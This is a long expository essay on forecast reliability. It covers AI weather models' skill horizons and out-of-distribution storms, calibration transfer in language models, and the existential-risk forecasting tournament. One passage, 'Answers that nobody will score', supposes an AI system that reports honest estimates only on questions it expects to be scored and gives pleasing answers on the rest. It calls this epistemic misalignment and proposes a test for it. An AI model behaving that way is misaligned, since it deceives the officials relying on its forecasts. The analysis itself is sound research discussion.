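*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now rival physics-based ones up to about two weeks ahead, and have recently begun to do so at about a month. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensemble forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, using a score that in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold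 (above 20°C, above 21°C and so on). Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Applying a simple statistical correction to ECMWF's output improved its score by 14%, so much of the AI model's lead may come from removing known biases.

Beucler and colleagues point out that the AI models also still depend on physics-based models for their training data and, usually, for the starting conditions of each forecast.

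### The skill horizon

Meteorologists measure skill against the historical average for the place and time of year:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ historical average's error)

The skill horizon is the lead time at which a forecast's skill falls to zero, so the forecast is no better than looking up past frequencies. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, show how hard this horizon is to extend. They trained AI models on a toy atmosphere, a chaotic ring of 40 linked variables. The training data ranged from less than one year's worth to 170 years' worth. More data improved the five-day forecasts, but at 15 days skill was close to zero regardless of how much data the model had.

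Chaos explains why. In the toy atmosphere, a small error in the starting conditions grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every three days, or about 150-fold in 15 days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately therefore extends the forecast by only 3 × ln(10), or about seven days. If politics works like this, as Reeves suspects, even a vastly better forecaster could predict only a little further ahead.

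A good forecaster recognizes when the horizon is too long for a specific prediction and falls back on the base rate. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, by Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Salient, describes an AI model that forecasts up to 126 days ahead and settles toward the historical average as the horizon lengthens. As it does, its forecasts lose the ability to distinguish occasions when an event will happen from those when it won't, but the probabilities it gives can still match how often events occur.

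How far ahead a model can forecast also depends on what it is forecasting. Howard and Barnes trained another model to forecast weekly sea levels at eight ports on the US East Coast, and it beat the historical average at individual ports even 12 weeks ahead. But its forecasts of how the ports would vary together were worse than random draws from past years. Someone could have relied on it for the chance of high water in New York but been misled about the chance of high water in both New York and Atlantic City in the same week. Good scores on single questions are therefore weak evidence of how well a model forecasts a catastrophe that requires several things to go wrong at once.

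### Removing the strongest storms

The cleanest test of transfer is to leave a kind of event out of a model's training data and then have the model predict it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) with FourCastNet, an AI model that needs little enough compute to be trained many times. From one training set they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out a quarter of the data, including roughly every cyclone of Category 3 or above. From a comparison set they removed the same amount at random but kept all the strong storms. They then tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached roughly Category 5.

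Hurricane Lee in 2023 was typical. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from models trained on strong storms reached Category 5 pressures, though about a day late. Every forecast from models trained without such storms showed Lee weakening at first, and none showed it exceeding about Category 3 within five days. Nothing in those forecasts indicated that they were unreliable. The two kinds of model scored about the same on ordinary global weather and on weaker cyclones, so a judge comparing their records would have had no reason to prefer either.

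Some skill transferred between oceans. The researchers also trained models on data that left out strong storms from only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models correctly forecast that every test storm in that ocean would intensify. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full data.

All the models had trained on plenty of storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these didn't help them forecast tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture. Skill did carry over to cyclones in another ocean, where the same process was at work. A forecaster's skill on border clashes and coups might likewise carry over to a nuclear crisis if similar processes drive them, but it is unclear whether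 they do.

The model could forecast well without learning the physics. Near the center of a cyclone, the wind should balance the pressure gradient in a known way. The model's forecasts violated this balance even when it had trained on all the storms and predicted their strength fairly well.

Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, but they expect newer models to fail in the same way because those models learn similarly. Later systems are better on storms in general. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast cyclones' positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, though it tended to underestimate peak winds. However, these models had trained on strong storms, so this doesn't test whether they could forecast a kind of storm that wasn't in their training data.

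### Forecasting broken records

Record-breaking weather provides another test. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines every case in 2020 in which a place on land was hotter, colder or windier than it had been in that calendar month at any time from 1979 to 2017. The 162,751 heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the year's temperatures, so they barely affected average scores. Most of the AI models beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, on average, but HRES beat all of them on records at nearly every horizon. The AI models' forecasts of records were too mild, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this to "an implicit ceiling".

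Even a perfect forecaster would show part of this pattern. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40°C, and the old record is 39°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38°C. Anyone who checks only the record-breaking days will find this forecast two degrees too low every time. Scoring forecasts only when disasters happen rewards people who always predict disaster, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

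Zhang is also an author of a later paper that examines the problem, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* It compares four models on records in 2022, pooling forecasts from one to ten days ahead. The results for heat were:

| Model | Type | Records it missed | Share of its record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | physics | 47% | 65% |
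| GraphCast | AI | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | AI | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | AI | 82% | 50% |

HRES does best on a score that ignores false alarms, but at longer horizons it usually does worst on one that penalizes them heavily. Biegert and colleagues separated discrimination from calibration and found that all four models had fairly similar discrimination and differed mostly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that, after every model is recalibrated in the same way, the AI forecasts contain more information about extremes than HRES in most settings. A forecast that is too mild, like the timid forecaster's 60%, can still be useful to a judge with enough resolved cases to work out the correction.

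The dilemma does not fully explain the original study's results, because HRES still performed best when Zhang and colleagues compared the models on measures that count false alarms. But *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that the models' ranking on temperature records can reverse when researchers use a different reconstruction of the actual weather.

So far, the evidence on heat mostly contradicts Zhang and colleagues' prediction that AI ensembles would probably have similar trouble with records. In Wessel and colleagues' comparison, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble three days ahead. Depending on the horizon, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The AI model was also well calibrated, since its probabilities implied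 almost exactly as many records as occurred. Its lead over ECMWF shrank to between 10% and 19% when the researchers scored both against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

This test was a little easy, because it defined records by the years up to 2017 and WeatherNext 2's training data ran through 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues used records up to 2021 and also tested thresholds well above them. In forecasts two days ahead, four AI ensembles beat ECMWF's by 18% to 34% at the old heat record, and by 55% to 62% at a threshold two standard deviations above it. The larger gain is limited evidence of good extrapolation, because only 28 cases passed the higher threshold and some may have belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from avoiding false alarms, whereas ECMWF's ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times too often. On the 28 real extremes, three of the four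 AI models did worse than ECMWF. Results for wind were mixed.

A local record may also be less novel to a global model. London passed 40°C for the first time in July 2022, but such heat is ordinary in many places covered by the model's training data. Like the cyclone models trained on strong storms in another ocean, these models may be applying what they learned elsewhere. The heat tests are good evidence that skill transfers between places, but much weaker evidence that it extends to weather with no precedent anywhere.

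### Weather from another climate

Global warming will eventually produce such weather. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) ran three AI models on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4°C colder than 2023, and 2049, as simulated by a physics-based climate model, was about 1.5°C warmer. The ten-day forecasts were skillful in all three climates. They were about as accurate for 2049 as for 2023, perhaps because the processes that move weather around change little as the planet warms. The 2049 forecasts were scored against the climate model's output, so this part of the test measures agreement with a simulation.

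The one worrying error was that AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, drifted toward the climate of its training data. Global temperature fell by 0.04°C per day in its 2049 forecasts and rose by 0.3°C over ten days in its 1955 forecasts. GraphCast had no overall drift in 2049, but only because cooling over land offset warming over the tropical oceans.

A drift of 0.04°C per day hardly matters to someone planning for next week, but if it continued at that rate, it would erase the 1.5°C of extra warming in less than six weeks. An error too small to spoil a ten-day score could therefore ruin a forecast for 2060, and scoring more ten-day forecasts would not show how the error builds up over decades.

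Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, found a similar split in AI models of the ocean. They tested the models against a physics-based simulation of the climate about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently across the seasons. The models reproduced the large-scale response of the upper ocean but not the slow changes in the deep ocean. A model that matched the average state of the training climate did not necessarily respond correctly when conditions changed.

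### Why climate projections can reach further

A climate projection for 2060 estimates how averages and extremes will shift if greenhouse gases rise by a given amount. The year 2060 is far beyond the skill horizon for weather, but the projection doesn't predict the weather on a particular day. Starting conditions therefore matter much less than outside influences on the climate, which scientists call forcing. Similarly, nobody can forecast Chicago's temperature on a particular day next January, but we can predict that January will be colder than July because the sun will be lower in the sky.

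Conservation of energy limits how the climate can change. If the Earth absorbs more energy than it radiates to space, the difference has to heat the oceans, land, ice or air. This law holds even at temperatures that nobody has yet recorded outdoors, and physicists can already measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Climate models also approximate processes too small to simulate, such as those in clouds, and these approximations are a major reason why the models disagree about how much warming to expect. Where the physics is less settled, as with the collapse of ice sheets, scientists rely more on expert judgment.

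Some old climate projections can now be checked. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations. Because a projection can miss through errors about either the climate or future emissions, the study also compared the warming per unit of forcing.

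For example, suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from an extra 1.5 watts per square meter of forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.6°C after an extra 1.0 watt. Both work out to 0.6°C per watt, so the projection was 50% too high only because the emissions assumed in it were too high. After this correction for forcing, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. James Hansen's middle projection from 1988 ran too hot mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons, which governments had just begun to restrict.

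Getting 14 out of 17 right is a thin track record. All the projections cover one planet and largely the same few decades of warming, so they are no more independent than forecasts about wars in the same decade. Someone choosing a policy in 1988 also couldn't have corrected the projections for later emissions. The projections are trustworthy at long range mainly because the physics behind them has passed many other tests, and the record confirms that the parts of that physics work together.

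### Records, mechanisms and politics

A forecaster's track record is enough to justify trusting it within the range of cases on which it has been scored. People can reasonably prefer WeatherNext 2's three-day forecasts without knowing how it works, and ECMWF's ensemble does worse even though it uses physics. Beyond that range, a track record alone is weak evidence, as FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones shows. Knowing the mechanism behind a forecast can justify trust there if people have tested the mechanism separately and have reason to think it still applies.

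Beucler and colleagues set two minimum requirements for AI climate models that would also suit a model of politics or technology. The model must take outside influences as explicit inputs, so that a user can change one and leave the others alone. Researchers must also test the model under conditions unlike those it was built on. A political model would have to predict what happens when a country doubles its missiles or signs a treaty, and be right in cases unlike those used to build it.

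A few parts of social life have constraints comparable to conservation of energy. Everyone who will be 40 in 2060 has already been born, and a population can change only through births, deaths and migration. These facts would help the official estimate how many people a food reserve must feed. Physics also limits technology, such as by setting a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. But such constraints mostly rule things out. A steady fall in the price of a technology is only another record of the past, unless someone can explain why it should continue.

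No known mechanism for war or political change has passed tests like those of climate physics. One candidate is deterrence theory, which holds that leaders won't start a war that would destroy their own country. Its main evidence is the absence of nuclear war since 1945, but some luck in a moderately risky world could also explain that. Carbon dioxide also behaves the same whatever physicists publish about it, while leaders can read deterrence theory and change their behavior, for example by pretending to be reckless.

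The 8% forecast shows what is missing. If the risk is the same every year, 8% over 35 years means about 0.24% per year:

1 − (1 − 0.0024)³⁵ ≈ 0.08

The formula does not explain why the annual risk would be 0.24%, or why it would stay there after a new weapon or a change of government. A forecaster could break the risk into steps, such as a false alarm, a leader who believes it, and a decision to launch. But no leader has launched nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm, so the forecaster would still have to estimate the probability of that last step by judgment.

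## Language models trained for calibration in one field and tested in another

A language model will give a probability for almost anything, so researchers can train one to give good probabilities in one field and test it in another. So far, calibration has often carried over, at least partly, while gains in discrimination mostly have not. None of these experiments tested forecasts decades ahead.

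### Rewarding honest probabilities

A developer who wants honest probabilities needs a reward that a model can't raise by misstating its best estimate. Suppose the model's best estimate is q but it states p. Its expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The logarithmic penalty used to train Go programs to estimate their chances of winning is also strictly proper, but many natural-looking penalties are not. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a model with a best estimate of 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would teach it to exaggerate.

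During training, the model typically answers each question several times. A program scores the answers against the outcome and adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely. According to *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a report from Anthropic's fellowship program for safety researchers, training on the Brier score improved calibration and discrimination on forecasting questions. Training the model to imitate examples improved discrimination less and made calibration worse.

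A proper score can still have side effects. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForecaster, a small model trained mainly on about 52,000 questions that other models wrote from news articles. Most ask for a name or a place, as in "Who will be Ukraine's next prime minister?" The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if the answer is wrong.

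A model that states its confidence q honestly gets an average reward of q² under this rule. If its best guess on a hard question has a 10% chance of being right, the average reward for guessing is only 0.01 higher than for giving up. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues then added a bonus of 1 for a right answer, which raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so the model still gets the highest average reward by stating q honestly.

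### Separating calibration from discrimination

To see what carries over between fields, researchers split the Brier score into parts. They group forecasts by stated probability. For each group, let w be its share of all the questions, p its forecast and f the fraction of its events that happened. If b is the base rate over all the questions, then:

Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b)

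The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The second measures discrimination, because it grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the base rate. The last term depends only on the questions.

The informed forecaster in the earlier table said 90% on 20 questions and 15% on the other 80, and the base rate was 30%. The calibration error is zero. The discrimination term is 0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.09, and the last term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The Brier score is therefore 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12, as before.

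### Training on two fields of biology and testing on a third

The most direct test of transfer comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a set of 96,000 hypotheses from real data in three fields: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes particular cancer cells need, and which genetic variants are linked to which human traits. The model reads a hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments, then gives the probability that another experiment, which it can't see, supports the hypothesis. In each field, the unseen experiment supports half of the hypotheses.

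GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277, both worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. They ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were much too low overall. Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3, a smaller open model, on all three fields with the logarithmic penalty, and it scored 0.177. To test transfer, they trained it again on two fields at a time and tested it on the third.

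| Field left out of training | Brier score with no training | Brier score after training on the other two fields | Brier score after training on all three | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and gene activity | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

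The last two columns show how much of the improvement from full training remained when the researchers left the field out of training. More than half of the gain in calibration remained in every field, but almost none of the gain in discrimination did. The 10% for drugs is within the margin of error of zero. Qwen3 mostly kept the little discrimination it had before training, and training on two fields didn't help it tell true hypotheses from false ones in the third. Similarly, training a system on elections and prices might correct the confidence of its forecasts about nuclear war without helping it recognize which crises are likely to lead to one.

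The good calibration may also be partly a result of the design. A model trained on two fields could learn that about half of all hypotheses are true, which was also the case in the third field. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may explain the transfer. In the raw data on cancer cells, the cell needs the gene in only 9.7% of the pairings of a gene with a type of cell. Someone who always said 50% about questions with a 10% base rate would have a calibration error of 0.4² = 0.16 and a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for someone who always said 10%. The low probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 might have been sensible for a natural sample. The same worry applies to forecasts of nuclear war, which has no known base rate.

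A model can score well in a field and still overreact to new evidence. The version of Qwen3 with the best Brier score overreacted to individual experiments, and its changes in log-odds should have been about 41% as large. For example, when it moved from 50% to 80%, the evidence typically justified moving only to about 64%. A forecaster with this fault could have an excellent record and still alarm an official unnecessarily whenever a crisis made the news.

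### Tests in other fields

Several other teams have studied whether a model can judge how likely its own answers are to be right. This is easier to test than forecasting, because the researchers already have the correct answers.

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, trained a tiny network to convert each raw signal of a model's confidence, such as the probability it assigned to the words in its answer, into a probability that the answer was right. This cut the average calibration error of one small model by about 22 percentage points on new questions from the same collection and by about 14 points on questions from a different collection, where discrimination barely changed. The benefit shrank as the collections became less alike. Training on general trivia reduced the error by 20 points on science questions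 but by only 9 on questions about obscure people and things.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. They fitted a correction that multiplies a model's log-odds by one number and adds another, then had a model reword the answers to express the corrected confidence. They used three datasets, made up of exam questions, reading-comprehension questions and questions about common misconceptions. A correction fitted on any one dataset reduced calibration error on both of the others, by 12% to 62% on average. Sometimes it did better than a correction fitted on the dataset being tested.

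Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the models' errors running in the same direction on all three sets. A correction that lowers a model's confidence helps where the model is overconfident and does harm where it is already too cautious, and the official can't tell which is true of its forecasts for 2060.

Training OpenForecaster to answer forecasting questions about the news also improved its calibration on short factual questions, graduate-level science questions and a broad academic exam. It also made the model's answers to questions about events up to 2028 more logically consistent. However, the facts and exam answers already existed when the model was asked about them, so it only had to judge what it knew, while a question about 2060 also requires judging what anyone could know.

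The clearest failure is in Kale (2026), *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*. Kale trained simple predictors to read a model's internal activity before it answered and estimate whether the answer would be right. Averaged over five open models, with 500 training examples, the results were:

| Where Kale tested the predictor | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| New questions from the same collection | 19 points |
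| A different collection in the same field | 27 points |
| A different field (facts, logic or mathematics) | 56 points |

Between 35% and 65% of the answers in each collection were right, so always saying 50% would have been off by at most 15 points. Even an error of 19 points is poor by comparison, although in its own field the predictor could distinguish some right answers from wrong ones. In a different field, ignoring the predictor would have been far better.

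*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports no correlation at all between accuracy in forecasting and accuracy in predicting academic reviews. This is limited evidence against transfer, because the paper compares different standing instructions, each averaged over about ten models, rather than individual models. The result shows that instructions that help with one task don't tend to help with the other, but leaves open whether a model that is good at one is better than average at the other. The instructions also made little difference to forecasting, with Brier scores from only 0.215 to 0.235, so noise could easily hide a real connection.

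#### When the model itself changes

Companies replace their models every few months, so a track record may belong to a system that no longer exists. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained confidence estimators on early versions of a model and tested them on later ones. They measured how well the estimators distinguished right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest model, these estimators scored 0.86 on all the trivia questions, close to the 0.90 for estimators trained on the later versions. But on questions that one version got right and another got wrong, the estimators trained on early versions scored 0.69, while those trained on later versions scored 0.83.

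The overall score was misleading because easy questions tend to stay easy. Copying the early version's confidence, without looking at the later version's answers, scored above 0.8 across all the questions but exactly 0.5 on the ones where the versions differed. In biomedicine, a field none of the estimators had trained on, those trained on the later versions lost most of their advantage, and both kinds did poorly. An official who keeps the same forecasting service through several upgrades should therefore be wary of a steady average score, because it could hide a loss of reliability on the questions where the new version gives a different answer.

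### Why calibration carries over more easily

A simple correction, such as making every forecast less extreme, can improve calibration a lot. The correction works in a new field if the base rate and the direction of the error are similar there. Discrimination requires knowing what makes one event more likely than another, and that knowledge is usually specific to the field. That is probably why Igoe and colleagues found that discrimination transferred so little, even between three fields of biology. Kale's predictors may have failed because the internal signs that a model can recall a fact differ from the signs that it can solve an equation.

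A model can lose calibration at longer horizons even when the field stays the same. Time-series models, which extend sequences of numbers such as sales or electricity use, tend to be overconfident when they forecast far ahead. One cause is that the model treats its own earlier forecasts as observations. Suppose a price changes each day by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of $1. After 100 days, the standard deviation of the total change is $10, because it grows with the square root of the number of days. A model that feeds its central forecast back in each day, as though it were the actual price, will still give a standard deviation of $1 for day 100. Its one-day forecasts are calibrated, but its 100-day ranges are only a tenth as wide as they should be.

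A language model that forecasts 2060 by reasoning through a single chain of plausible steps could easily make this mistake, which weather forecasters avoid by using ensembles.

### What calibration alone is worth

Suppose calibration transfers to an official's question but discrimination doesn't. To see how much the forecast is worth in that case, consider 100 possible events, of which 30 will happen. Each would cause $100 million in damage, and protecting against each costs $40 million, so protection is worthwhile when the probability is above 40%.

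| Source of probabilities | What the official protects against | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The official's own guess of 50% for everything | all 100 events | $4.0 billion |
| A calibrated forecaster who says 30% for everything | nothing | $3.0 billion |
| The informed forecaster | the 20 events given 90% | $2.0 billion |

The forecaster with no discrimination saves the official $1 billion by correcting the base rate, and the informed one saves another $1 billion by identifying the most likely events. If the official already knew the 30% base rate, the first forecaster would save the official nothing.

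For rare catastrophes, a forecaster who was calibrated overall but couldn't tell more likely events from less likely ones might give 2% to a nuclear war, a severe pandemic and a failure of the power grid alike. The official could use this to set a total budget for emergencies but not to divide it among them. Even the total would depend on 2% being right on average, which practice in other fields can't establish.

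The opposite fault, like the timid forecaster's, is easier to fix. Igoe and colleagues fitted a simple correction of the same kind to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, using other hypotheses from each field, and the models' Brier scores fell to 0.206 and 0.200. The models' original forecasts already separated good hypotheses from bad ones. But the correction required thousands of outcomes from the same fields, and the official has none for nuclear wars.

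### Answers that nobody will score

Even if a model's abilities carry over, it is unclear whether the model will use them in the same way on questions that will never be scored. Two systems could forecast next year's events equally well, but for 2060 one might give its best estimate while the other gives whatever answer readers tend to find reasonable. As with the friendly and hostile oracles, no one could tell the two apart by their scores on resolved questions, and training on those scores would favor neither.

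In experiments by Wang and colleagues, confidence estimators' good performance in one setting left their behavior in another almost completely undetermined. In one experiment, they trained a single estimator on two versions of a model at once, using correct labels for one version and random labels for the other. Its performance generally collapsed on the version with random labels, but it did as well as before on the version with correct labels. In another experiment, two estimators did almost equally well on a finished model (0.87 and 0.89) but very differently on an early version of it (0.86 and 0.67).

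The think tank Forethought calls this kind of problem "epistemic misalignment", meaning that an AI system's judgments are aimed at something other than the truth. The system need not be hostile, like the deceivers in Deception Chess, or even have a plan. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters don't know what will happen in 2060, so they can only reward answers about it that seem true to them, and an answer that sounds balanced and agrees with respectable opinion will probably do well. A system could then learn to report its best estimate on questions that seem likely to be scored against the outcome, and to give sensible-sounding answers to the rest. Those sensible-sounding answers would seem the most trustworthy, even though they were the least based on evidence.

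There is a little evidence that training a model to forecast accurately also makes it more honest in other ways. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports that training on the Brier score made models somewhat less inclined to favor inoffensive answers over accurate ones. But across all the kinds of training it describes, about half of the tests on a different measure of truth-seeking showed no benefit or a decline. The official therefore can't assume that a system trained to forecast accurately will be candid about everything else.

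Researchers could test directly whether a forecaster behaves differently when it expects no score. They could take several hundred questions that will resolve within a few months, tell the system that half of them will never be scored, and then score them all. If it did worse on that half, the official would have good reason to distrust its answers about 2060. If it did equally well, the result would be only mildly reassuring, because the system might not have believed the researchers, whereas it could tell from the date alone that a question about 2060 won't be scored soon.

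## Superforecasters and experts on the risk of extinction by 2100

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that raised the official's problem with human advisors. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The superforecasters had excellent records on other questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most had earned the title in a geopolitical tournament, and their lead on geopolitics lasted for several years. The experts typically worked on the dangers in question at universities, research labs or think tanks, so the reason to believe them was their knowledge of the subject.

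### Four months of argument

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The merged groups debated the questions again and revised their forecasts. Teams wrote up the main arguments on both sides, and the organizers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

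Most of the medians below come from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The experts' figure for nuclear war comes from a reader of the full report. "Extinction" includes any fall in the human population below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts in that field | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
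| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates of extinction risk was nearly as large for nuclear war as for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. The experts' higher figure for AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect disaster, as well as their knowledge of AI.

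The smallest of these numbers may be unreliable. When the institute surveyed the public, people's estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower if they answered in odds ("1 in...") than if they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that the format affected tournament participants less, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views.

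Few participants changed their minds, even though they were offered money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It would make more sense if they were looking for support for what they already thought, which is safer when nobody will be able to show them they were wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones.

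Some participants blamed the format. They debated in comment threads with mostly anonymous strangers, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate is not a good guide to what AI researchers in general believed, because 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

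Still, the disagreement mattered less for some decisions than one might expect from the forecasts. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the various dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, so a donor with a little more money to spend could have followed either group. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when dividing a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the dangers.

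### Paying people to predict each other

Rewarding good forecasts about extinction is hard. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a prize to be collected after a global catastrophe motivates nobody. A forecaster who will be paid only if the world survives does best by reporting no risk.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to pay forecasters immediately. The organizer divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

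Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 5%, and thinks the other team's median is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. If her penalty is the squared distance from that median, her expected penalties are:

reporting 5%: ½ × (0.04² + 0.02²) = 0.0010

reporting 2%: ½ × (0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.0001

She should report 2%, even though she believes 5%. If the other team's median turns out to be 2%, her score is perfect, which shows that she understands the other team. Her score would be the same whether the real chance of extinction was 0.1% or 20%.

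Reciprocal scoring elicits a forecaster's real opinion only if she expects the other team to reach roughly the same conclusion. Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain why she might, using the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious research suggests 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three answers match, they could settle on any of these numbers. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer, then 500 million is the only number they can all settle on. That expectation looks doubtful for extinction, because the two groups in the tournament spent months on the research and still ended up a factor of eight apart.

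Private knowledge causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team hasn't seen it. Large teams make this less likely to happen. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A larger team doesn't help if everyone on it would dismiss the article.

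The main experiment gave encouraging results, but it was an easy test. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers told one group that they would score its forecasts against the outcomes, a second that they would use the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters instead, and a third that they would not score its forecasts. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40) and both beat the third. On a measure that used the whole range of each person's forecast, scoring against outcomes worked slightly better (p = 0.03).

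Lehmann objects that this wasn't really a test of two teams predicting each other, because the panel's prizes depended on the outcomes and participants could reasonably treat its forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. Neither team has an outcome to aim at when forecasting extinction. He also describes an experiment with a related method in which players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and were less truthful than people paid a flat fee. Although that game made cheating unusually easy, he concludes that the evidence for all such methods is too weak to recommend using them yet. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who invented the method, call it a "silver standard" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* and say that researchers should trust it only where it performs well against objective measures.

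The tournament used a modified version of reciprocal scoring. For questions beyond 2030, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted the median forecasts of superforecasters and experts. This removed the reason for participants to adjust their own forecasts to improve their reciprocal score, but that score depended only on their predictions about other people.

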